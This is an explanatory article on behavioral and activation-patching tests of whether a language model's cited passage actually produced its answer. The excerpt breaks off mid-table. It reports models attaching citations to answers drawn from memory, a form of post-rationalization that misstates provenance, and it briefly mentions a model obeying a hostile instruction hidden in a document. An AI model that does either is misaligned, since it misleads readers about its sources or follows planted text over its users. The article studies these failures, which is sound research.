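# Testing Inside a Language Model Whether a Cited Passage Caused Its Answer

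## What does it mean for a cited passage to drive an answer?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, using numerical weights that its developers set by training it on a very large body of writing. It can answer many questions from those weights alone, and the information it can state this way is called its parametric memory. Because this memory has gaps and errors, developers often add a retriever, which finds passages relevant to the question, and the system places them in the prompt. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many RAG systems also have the model cite its sources by putting a marker, such as "[1]", after a statement. The marker points to a stretch of the supplied text, called the cited passage.

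Readers tend to take the citation marker as a record of where the statement came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call it "a promise about provenance". But a model can cite a passage that supports its answer without having used that passage. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asks for the capital of Uganda. The model answers "Kampala" and cites the sentence. It might well have given the same answer without the passage, and a reader can't tell from the output whether the passage contributed.

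Researchers can test whether a model used a cited passage in two ways. A behavioral test changes the input text and observes only the output. An internal test reads or changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. How much either test can establish depends on what "used" means, since the word can describe several different relations between a passage and an answer.

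### How a model answers from passages and cites them

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for scoring citations automatically, which shows the basic procedure. The prompt contains an instruction, two worked demonstrations, a handful of numbered 100-word passages, and the question. The model writes its answer and citation markers in a single stream of text, and it produces the opening bracket of a marker by the same process as any word.

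*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of citing sources. In generation-time citation, the model chooses each citation as it writes, based on the text so far and the evidence in the prompt. In post-hoc citation, the system drafts the whole answer first and then attaches sources in a second pass. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a third method, in which the system selects passages beforehand and the model writes only from those.

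Commercial products produce citations in more than one way. According to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the documentation for its Command models, the default "accurate" mode for streamed answers generates the entire response and then maps citations onto segments of it, while a "fast" mode writes the citations inline. Cohere claims that in fast mode a citation appears at the exact moment the model uses a piece of external context. This is a causal claim, and the documentation offers no test of it. Anthropic's *Citations*, the corresponding documentation for the Claude models, describes software that splits documents into sentences and converts the model's citations, which follow a standard format, into quoted text and locations. Anthropic makes the more modest promise that the returned passages will support each claim, which concerns agreement between two texts.

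### Correct citations and faithful citations

Most evaluations also measure agreement, counting a citation as correct if its passage supports the statement. Gao and colleagues check this with a second model, trained to judge whether one text entails another. A statement counts as supported if its cited passages, joined together, entail it. To detect superfluous citations, they remove a passage from the judging model's input and check whether the remaining ones still entail the statement. The answer stays the same throughout, so the procedure gives no information about how it arose.

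One of the paper's own baselines shows this limitation. ChatGPT answered questions with no passages in the prompt, and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the attached passages fully supported 26.7 percent of the statements, compared with 73.6 percent when the model received five passages and cited them itself. Although 26.7 percent is a poor citation score, the model wrote all of those supported statements without having received the passages.

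Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore ask for more. Let *s* be a statement that the model has generated, and let *A* be the set of documents that the system retrieved as context. Citing document *a* for *s* is faithful if

- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal impact on *s*.

A faithful citation is thus a correct citation whose passage also helped to bring the statement about. (Older papers sometimes use "faithfulness" for mere support, which has caused a good deal of confusion.)

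Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The context holds one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's night-life. If the model answers "Berlin", cites the document on the capital, and used that document to produce the answer, the citation is faithful. But the model may instead have produced the answer from parametric memory and then found a document that agreed with it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The citation is still correct, and the printed output, including the citation marker, is identical in both cases. Post-rationalization can also produce a visibly wrong citation, as when the model cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin".

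A passage can also influence an answer without containing it, a less familiar case that Wallat and colleagues include in a diagram. For example, a document on where the German parliament meets might make a model more likely to answer "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital, even though it never mentions a capital. Citing the document would correctly show what influenced the model, but the document would not support the answer. Causal impact and support are independent properties, so they need separate tests.

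Faithfulness may not matter much to a reader who can check a short factual claim against the cited passage. If the passage supports the claim, the reader has grounds to believe it wherever the model got it. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc methods as the first choice for high-stakes work, partly because human judges found every claim properly supported in 78 percent of post-hoc outputs, against 69 percent for generation-time citation. Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in law and medicine are often too complex for such checking to be reliable, so people rely on the citation marker instead. Faithfulness also matters when the documents change. If the model answered from parametric memory, it may give the same answer after the passage is corrected or updated, and readers could not tell this from its record of correct citations.

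Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract and derive two testable consequences from it. First, adding irrelevant documents should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. Second, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either generate a different statement or reach the same statement by a different process, such as relying on memory. That last case creates a serious difficulty for behavioral tests, because the output does not show that the process changed.

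### The parts of a transformer

Looking for such a change requires some knowledge of how the model works. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, though OpenAI has not disclosed the design of its recent ones. Such a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then assigns each token position a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

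The layers do not overwrite the vector. Each one reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. In a model with 32 layers, the final vector at a position is

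final vector = token's initial vector + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂

where each *a* is the output of an attention layer and each *m* the output of an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron). Because the total is a plain sum, a researcher can ask how much a single component added to it. Some caution is in order here. If a₁ had been different, the later layers would have read a different vector and produced different outputs, so a component's term in the sum is not the whole of its causal effect.

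An attention layer consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one, using two separate calculations. The first determines where the head attends. The head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each available position. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position receives, and the shares add up to one. The second calculation determines what the head copies. The head computes a value vector from each position, sums these vectors weighted by the attention shares, transforms the total, and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable.

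Suppose that after the words "The capital of Uganda is", a head at the position of "is" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Kampala" in the passage and 0.2 to everything else. Its output is then mostly the value computed at "Kampala". If that value encodes the identity of the city, the head has carried the answer forward. If it encodes only that the word is a proper noun, or that it opens a sentence, the head has contributed almost nothing to the choice of "Kampala" over another city, even though it attended strongly to the passage.

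*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an MLP layer as a small network that processes each token position independently. It can transform the information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. The passage can therefore affect the position where the model chooses its next word only through attention heads, possibly by way of intermediate positions such as those of the question. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so replacing a word in the passage leaves every vector before that word unchanged.

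After its last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) treats only the differences between logits as meaningful. The logit difference between two candidate tokens is the score of one minus the score of the other. If "Kampala" has a logit of 18 and "Gulu", another Ugandan city, has 15, the difference is 3, and the model gives "Kampala" about 20 times the probability of "Gulu" (e³ ≈ 20). A logit difference can also reveal changes too small to alter the output word. If removing the passage lowers the difference from 3 to 1, the passage had an effect, even though "Kampala" is still more probable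 than "Gulu".

The model then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. It therefore generates an inline citation marker after the answer, with the answer already part of the input.

### Three causal questions

This order of events makes it possible to separate three questions that discussions of "using a source" often run together.

The definition by Wallat and colleagues depends on whether the passage affected the answer. To test this, one changes the passage, keeps the rest of the prompt fixed, and sees whether the answer or the logit difference behind it changes.

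A passage can affect the citation marker without changing the answer. In a case reported by Khan and Bhuyan, a model with seven billion parameters correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in a Batman film, and cited an article on Ledger. The context also contained a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When Khan and Bhuyan appended four words of the model's own answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to that summary and ran the model again, the answer was the same but the marker pointed to the cartoon summary. They take this as a sign of post-rationalization, and the marker clearly followed surface wording. But the case does not settle where the answer came from, since the article on Ledger was in the prompt both times and may have driven the answer both times.

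*Did the computation of the answer affect the citation marker?* The marker could depend on the answer as a word or on the process that selected it. When the model computes the marker, its attention heads can read the word "Kampala" in the reply and match it to "Kampala" in the passage. They can also read the activations at the position where the model selected "Kampala", which may carry traces of whether the name came from the passage or from the weights. The marker depends on how the answer arose only in the second case. Typing "Kampala" into the reply by hand would not distinguish the two cases, because the activations depend only on the tokens and would be the same. An experimenter has to alter the activations that produced the answer, keep the word in place, and see whether the marker changes.

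Suppose the passage did supply "Kampala", but the marker appeared only because "Uganda" occurs in both the passage and the question. That citation meets every condition in the formal definition of faithfulness, even though the same marker would have appeared if the model had answered from memory. Wallat and colleagues seem to want something stronger when they discuss Berlin, where the model cites the document *because* it used it. They also call post-hoc citations unfaithful by design, although a passage attached in a second pass may well have shaped the draft. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) explicitly adopts the stronger reading, on which a citation is faithful if it occurs only when the model's internal computation genuinely used the document to construct the answer. The formal definition leaves open whether the marker depends on how the model computed the answer, so that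 has to be investigated separately.

### The Uganda example in three versions

The prompt about Kampala comes from van Dort and Heuss, who used it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They instruct the model to cite the document if it contains relevant information, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They also start the reply for the model with "The capital of Uganda is". They ran each such question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one that had the same sentence structure. A version with a false capital adds a conflict between the document and the model's own knowledge, which their pair lacks.

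| Supplied passage | Answer if the passage decides | Answer if parametric memory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | Kampala | Kampala |
| Gulu is the capital of Uganda. | Gulu | Kampala |
| Lusaka is the capital of Zambia. | (none available) | Kampala |

When the passage is true, the model could have taken "Kampala" from the passage or from memory. When the passage is false, the two sources give different answers, so a reply of "Gulu" suggests that the model used the passage. Citing the passage for "Gulu" would still be correct, because a citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, even when the statement is false. The passage about Zambia tests whether the model can answer "Kampala" from memory. The instructions require it to give that answer without a citation marker, so any marker is spurious.

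A model might well answer "Gulu" when the passage names Gulu, and "Kampala" when the passage is about Zambia. This would show that the passage and the model's memory can each determine the answer alone. With the true passage, the answer would then probably be overdetermined, because either source would be enough to produce "Kampala". If the true passage were deleted, the model would still answer "Kampala", whether or not the passage had influenced its original answer.

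Two logit differences measure the effects on the answer and the citation marker separately. The logit of "Kampala" minus the logit of "Gulu" measures the model's preference between the candidate answers. For the marker, van Dort and Heuss use the logit of the token that opens a citation, a space followed by a bracket, minus the logit of the period that would end the sentence.

For the prompt with the true passage, we can make three claims that differ in strength. Correlation would mean that some measurement, such as the share of attention that a head gives to the passage, rises and falls with the model's preference for "Kampala" across many runs, whether or not it contributes to that preference. Causal influence would mean that the passage affects the answer, or the process that produces it, when the rest of the prompt stays the same. Basing would mean that the model answers "Kampala" because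 the passage names Kampala as the capital, and not, say, because the word "Uganda" in the passage triggered a fact already stored in the weights.

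## What does removing or editing the passage show?

Behavioral tests are the easiest way to find out whether a passage mattered, because they don't require access to the model's activations. The three common edits are deleting the passage, planting words from the answer in a different passage, and replacing a fact in the passage with a false one. Published rates of unfaithful citation range from about 1 to 57 percent. Much of that variation comes from the choice of edit, so the rates mean little without knowing how they were measured.

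### Deleting the passage

The basic deletion test is called leave-one-out. The researcher removes one passage, keeps the rest of the prompt, and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. If *R* is the answer, *C* the supplied text, *Q* the question and *s* the passage, then

score(*s*) = log p(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log p(*R* | *C* without *s*, *Q*)

The model can assign a probability to each token of its original answer, so it doesn't have to write a new one. If removing the passage lowers the probability of "Kampala" from 0.96 to 0.48, the score is log(0.96/0.48), or about 0.69. If the probability doesn't change, the score is zero.

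When a system returns only text, the researcher has to regenerate the answer and compare it with the original. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, scored each passage by how much removing it changed the answer's wording and list of citations. In their one worked example, about the nationality of two film directors, one cited passage had only weak influence, while seven uncited passages shifted the output. This is thin evidence because the measure counts mere rewording as influence. They also note that an unchanged answer does not show that a passage had no effect.

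Redundancy is a more serious problem. If two passages both state that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, removing either one alone may not change the answer. Both passages then score zero, even though the model needed one of them.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many passages at once, at random. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the supplied text into *d* sources, usually single sentences.
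2. Keep or delete each source with equal probability, and record the probability *f* of the original answer given what remains. Repeat this for several random selections.
3. Convert each probability to the logit scale, *g* = log(*f* / (1 − *f*)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts *g* from the sources present: *g* ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_d*v*_d, where *v* is 1 if the source is present and 0 if it is absent.

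The weight *w* of a source is its attribution score. The third step converts probabilities to logits because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to predict with a straight line. On the logit scale, a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 is a change of 0.75, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.50 is a change of 0.20.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights using LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also reduces the number of runs needed. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, where two of the text's 98 sentences accounted for most of the effect, 32 random deletions were enough, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs.

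Cohen-Wang and colleagues say their scores measure contributive attribution, which is how much a source influenced the output, rather than corroborative attribution, which is whether the source supports it. Their method, ContextCite, works well when the model would have been very unlikely to produce the output without the text. When the researchers hid a hostile instruction in a document and the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

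Random deletion reduces the redundancy problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose having at least one of the two Kampala passages raises *g* by an amount *G*. In the random runs, each passage matters only when the other is absent, which happens half the time, so each gets a weight of about *G*/2. With five such passages, each matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one run out of sixteen. The resulting weight of about *G*/16 is small enough for LASSO to set to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking its predictions on a few random deletions that weren't used to fit it.

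Knowledge stored in the model's weights acts like another copy of the passage that can't be deleted from the prompt, so the passage gets a low score whenever either source would be enough to produce the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present this as the correct result for a model that knows the fact and does not rely on the passage, but the score would be just as low if the model had taken the answer from the passage. A small drop after deletion therefore doesn't show whether the model used the passage, although a large drop is good evidence that the passage contributed.

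Deletion can also mislead for reasons unrelated to memory. Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one, for instance by making "he" refer to a different person. A statement in the answer can also depend on the passage through an earlier statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age ultimately comes from the document, but the test keeps the answer's first sentence, so the model can work out the age from that sentence and the document scores low.

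### Planting words in another passage

Deleting a passage reveals little about the citation marker, since a model can hardly cite a passage that is no longer in the prompt. To study the marker, Wallat and colleagues left the supporting passage unchanged and added a distraction elsewhere. This applies their condition that irrelevant additions should leave a faithful citation in place.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages, with citations. The researchers then took a cited statement from the answer, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a document that gave no factual context for it. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered document for that statement. In the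 Uganda example, this would mean adding just the word "Kampala" to the end of a passage about coffee exports.

The results depended heavily on which document received the words. Command R+ cited the document in 12 percent of cases (116 of 936) when it was chosen at random, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

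The paper's abstract states that attributed answers often lack faithfulness, "up to 57% of the citations". That figure comes from deliberately altered prompts, in the most affected of three conditions, and counts citations that appeared after the alteration. It does not measure how many of the model's citations are unfaithful in general. The model's original citation, made before the alteration, may have been faithful. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so the altered document may have been added to the original citation without replacing it. The figure does show that adding a few matching words to a document on a related subject can often lead the model to cite it.

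Wallat and colleagues also had no comparison run without the planted words, and Khan and Bhuyan supplied one in September 2026. They define the effect of planting as a difference:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

Their baseline model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model from Alibaba, which they instructed to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most letters. In "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", these words are "The capital of Uganda", which leaves out the answer. They appended the words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, then checked whether the citation for the same sentence moved to that passage.

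The model cited the passage containing the planted words for 14.0 percent of claims on Natural Questions, the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used. The rates were 9.1 and 14.8 percent on QAMPARI and HAGRID, two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth, whose passages come from the wider web. The comparison rate in this condition is zero by construction, because without the planted words the prompt is identical to the original one. The model always chose the most probable token, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

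The control mattered far more when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. When they counted a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, the rate without planted words was 100 percent, because they had selected these passages for being cited. Planting words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, to between 79 and 90 percent. Without the control, those rates would look like strong evidence of post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

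This makes the lack of a control harder to overlook, but it does not show that the 55 percent reported for Command R+ is an artifact, since Wallat and colleagues did look at citations for the same statement. Khan and Bhuyan also object that the original study counted only the cases in which the planted words reappeared in the new answer. In their own runs, the same words reappeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers with nothing planted, because the model had written them the first time.

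The gap between 57 and 14 percent on the same question set probably has several causes. The models and the planted words differ, and under the rule of one citation per sentence, a planted passage can be cited only in place of the original. Training for correct answers seems to make little difference. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards for right answers, stayed within five points of its rate on every question set.

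Even a clean result from this test needs careful interpretation. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that after planting, the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it might simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this happens. When a citation moves, as in the Heath Ledger case, the move shows only what determined where the model put the citation marker.

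### Replacing a value in the passage

A researcher can test the answer itself by making the passage disagree with the model's memory, as in the version of the Uganda prompt that names Gulu as the capital. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this on a large scale in *Cited but Unused*, using dates and other numbers. They took a value that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model reported the false value, they labeled the claim contextual. If it repeated the original value, they labeled the claim parametric, meaning that it came from memory. They discarded answers that contained neither value and questions that mentioned the original value.

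In one of their examples, they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. In another, the edited passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the same model answered 1037, the correct year, and cited two passages that now contradicted its answer.

Abbas and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5, mainly on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Of the claims they could classify, the share that came from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, reached 13.3 percent. Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory had a citation,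 so a citation did not indicate where a claim came from.

These percentages are not fixed properties of the models. They depend on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, claims from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model accepts a slightly wrong date more readily than an absurd one, and rejecting an absurd date is arguably reasonable. Abbas and colleagues therefore suggest that their test measures resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest change comes closest to testing where the answer came from. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B also rose from 5.4 percent with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6 percent with four.

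An error in the first version of the procedure had a similar effect. The researchers had edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that read 2016 from the title would then appear to have answered from memory. Human annotators exposed the problem by disagreeing with the automatic labels. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7 to 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B on ASQA and from 22.3 to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Abbas and colleagues estimate that the error had inflated their results about twofold overall. The same error can occur in any substitution test if the original value remains somewhere in the prompt.

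Qwen2.5-14B, the largest Qwen model, also gave a kind of answer not anticipated in the procedure. In 25.7 percent of its records, it reported the false value, gave the value it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version did this once, and Llama-3.1-8B did it five times. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as contextual because they assert the passage's value. Without them, Qwen2.5-14B's rate of claims from memory would rise from 13.3 to 20.0 percent. Three annotators judged 120 of the model's answers without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict agreed with the labels 83 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned answers that followed the passage while objecting to it.

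Editing the passage to name Gulu instead of Kampala forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory, which deleting the passage does not. But a reply of "Gulu" is direct evidence only about the edited prompt. The original passage agreed with the model's memory, so the model may have relied on memory until the two conflicted. A reply of "Kampala" to the edited prompt is no more conclusive. It shows that memory prevailed over the edited passage, but the original passage might still have made that answer more probable. Abbas and colleagues accept that a model might use a passage and still give the same answer after the passage is edited, in which case their label would be wrong.

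### Can the source be detected without an edit?

Editing the passages and generating a second answer for every claim takes a lot of computation, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether a measurement that needs less could predict the outcome. They scored the same claims with ten methods and compared the scores with the labels from the substitution test. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

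| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment checking | Whether any retrieved passage supports the claim | 0.45–0.55 |
| Leave-one-out | The largest fall in the claim's probability when one passage is removed | 0.541–0.667 |
| ContextCite (Qwen2.5-7B only) | Weights fitted to 64 random deletions | 0.507 |
| Sentence-level contrast | The change in the whole sentence's probability when all passages are removed | 0.60–0.73 |
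| Token-level contrast | The change in the model's predictions at the disputed number when all passages are removed | 0.70–0.88, mean 0.79 |

Entailment checking, the standard way to evaluate citations, did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, since a citation chosen to agree with the answer will pass the check. That explanation holds for ordinary prompts but fits their own experiment less well, because they had edited the remembered value out of every passage. The cited passage therefore could not agree with a claim from memory, and a reliable checker should have detected the mismatch. Instead, the checker gave claims from memory a higher average score than claims from the passages. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from checkers failing to detect a changed number. The three other checkers that the researchers tried did little better.

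The weak results for deletion have a different explanation. Abbas and colleagues argue that removing a passage removes its support for every candidate value at once, and does not make the model choose between the value in the passage and the value in memory. If other passages or the weights can supply the same value, its probability barely falls, whichever source the model had relied on. Deletion measures how much a passage adds to the probability of a claim, which can be small even when the model took its answer from that passage. ContextCite's score of 0.507 on one model is therefore not evidence that it fails at its intended task of predicting the effect of removing sources.

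The best method also removes passages, but it removes all of them and compares the model's entropy with and without them only at the token where the disputed number begins. Entropy is low when the model strongly favors one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. If the model already strongly favors "1977" with no passages in the prompt, adding them changes the entropy little, and the claim counts as suspicious. Measuring at one token helps because the other tokens in the sentence, which has a dozen or so, dilute the signal. However, the researchers knew which number was in dispute, and that information would not be available in ordinary use. When they scored every number in the answer and took the most suspicious, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

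The change in entropy when the passages are removed may not show how much they contributed, because most of its predictive power came from the run without them. On five of the six models, the entropy without the passages predicted the label almost exactly as well as the change did, and the entropy with the passages did no better than chance.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal measures what the model knew (what it could state without the passages), not what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, and it answered 29 of these (13.2 percent) from memory in the substitution test. Of the 205 claims where it could not, it answered only 6 (2.9 percent) from memory. An answer from memory was therefore more than four times as likely when the model knew the fact, but the model still followed the edited passage for the other 191 facts it knew.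 A detector that flags known facts will mostly flag claims like these 191, and among the known facts alone the AUROC fell to 0.651.

Such a detector would not be much use to a reader, because fewer than half of the flagged claims had come from memory. This was true even for the model with the best results, whatever share of claims Abbas and colleagues flagged. They tested only methods that use the model's output probabilities, and they say attention and hidden states could carry information that the output lacks.

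## How does activation patching trace a passage's effect?

Activation patching tests the computation between a model's input and output, which behavioral tests don't examine. A researcher runs the model on two slightly different prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If copying the output of a single attention head changes the answer from "Gulu" to "Kampala", that head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

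### The procedure

In the Uganda example, the clean prompt contains "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the corrupted prompt contains "Gulu is the capital of Uganda". ("Corrupted" is the customary term, although the sentence is still ordinary English.) The rest of the prompt stays the same. The two names should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run matches a position in the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* divides the procedure into three runs:

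1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers then compute from the new value.

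The score compares the logit difference, here "Kampala" minus "Gulu", across the three runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half the difference between the two prompts. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a negative score means it made "Gulu" even more likely. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest.

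The two prompts differ only in the name of the capital, so patching the initial vectors at that name turns the corrupted run into the clean run and must give a score of 1. Patching the final vector at the last position must also give 1, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. The scores for patches between these two points show the route from the name to the answer.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, traced a route of this kind in computer code. They wrote 45 sets of short Python functions in which a comment or function name either agreed with the code or contradicted it. The versions lined up token for token, and the researchers patched the residual stream in both directions in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. When the models predicted a function's output, patching had the most effect at the changed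 words in the early layers, a few positions later in the middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the late layers. Both conflicting sources were in the prompt, so the experiment does not show how a model weighs a passage against its memory.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the clean answer. To test whether the model needs those activations to keep its answer, researchers use noising, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the two tests can give different results.

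Suppose the model answers from the passage only if one head copies "Kampala" and another detects that the passage is about the country in the question. If both heads lack this information in the corrupted run, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back. Breaking either one in the clean run removes the answer. Now suppose that either the passage or parametric memory is enough to produce "Kampala". If one route is broken in the clean run, the model still answers "Kampala" through the other. In a corrupted run where neither route supplies "Kampala", restoring either one brings the answer back.

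| Mechanism | Restore one part in the corrupted run | Break one part in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts needed (AND) | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either part enough (OR) | Answer restored | No effect |

The prompt with the true passage probably resembles the OR case, so breaking the route from the passage may leave "Kampala" in place, just as deleting the passage may. Restoring avoids this problem, but it needs a corrupted prompt in which memory can't supply "Kampala" either, such as one where both the passage and the question are about Zambia. If restoring the heads that read the passage then produces "Kampala", those heads can deliver the answer without the model's knowledge of Uganda. This doesn't show that they caused the answer to the original prompt, where memory was also available.

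Few mechanisms in a real model are strict gates. The residual stream is a sum, and Heimersheim and Nanda observe that most patching effects add up in the logits. Breaking the route from the passage may therefore lower the logit difference even if the model still answers "Kampala". Other components can partly compensate for the break, which makes the drop smaller.

Restoring a late-layer activation can bring back the answer wherever the answer came from, because that activation already reflects what earlier layers computed in the clean run. A high score for a late component therefore shows only that the information reached it, and the researcher has to patch earlier components to find where the information came from.

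### Total, direct and indirect effects

*PatchLens* (2026) explains that activation patching applies causal mediation analysis, which sets an intermediate variable, called the mediator, to the value it would have had under a different input. The analysis divides a cause's effect into the part that passes through the mediator and the part that does not.

Let the mediator be one attention head, and let Y(*passage*, *head*) be the logit difference when the prompt contains one passage but the head has the output it would have had with another. Write K for the passage naming Kampala and G for the one naming Gulu. The earlier numbers give Y(K, K) = 4, Y(G, G) = −2 and Y(G, K) = 1. Suppose also that putting the head's corrupted output into the clean run gives Y(K, G) = 2. Then

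- total effect = Y(K, K) − Y(G, G) = 6
- indirect effect through the head = Y(G, K) − Y(G, G) = 3
- direct effect = Y(K, G) − Y(G, G) = 4

The direct and indirect effects add up to 7, although the total is 6. Restoring the head in the corrupted run gains 3, while breaking it in the clean run loses only 2, because the head's contribution depends on the rest of the model. If every component added a fixed amount, the gain and the loss would be equal. "Direct" here means only that the effect bypasses this head, and it may still pass through many other components.

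A researcher can measure the passage's total effect without patching, by changing the passage and comparing logits. Patching shows how that effect is distributed inside the model. It can also reveal influences that cancel out. For example, if one route raises the logit for "Kampala" and another lowers it by the same amount, a behavioral test would show no effect.

Path patching restricts a change to one connection between components, whereas ordinary patching can affect everything computed after the patched component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes path patching as extending patching to the edges of the computational graph, the network of connections through which components pass information. To test only a head's direct connection to the logits, the researcher replaces that head's term in the final sum of the residual stream and keeps the outputs of all later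 components unchanged.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that patching components one at a time can't tell apart. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's result and strengthens or weakens it. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case. For a cited passage, this test could distinguish a head that writes "Kampala" into the final vector from one that only causes a later layer to recall it.

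### The choice of contrast

Patching finds the components that respond to the difference between two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with prompts about the countries led by Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Swapping the names can locate components that distinguish the two leaders, but it can't detect a component that only represents that the answer must be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

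| Corrupted passage | What differs from the true passage | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Gulu is the capital of Uganda. | The city | The identity of the stated capital |
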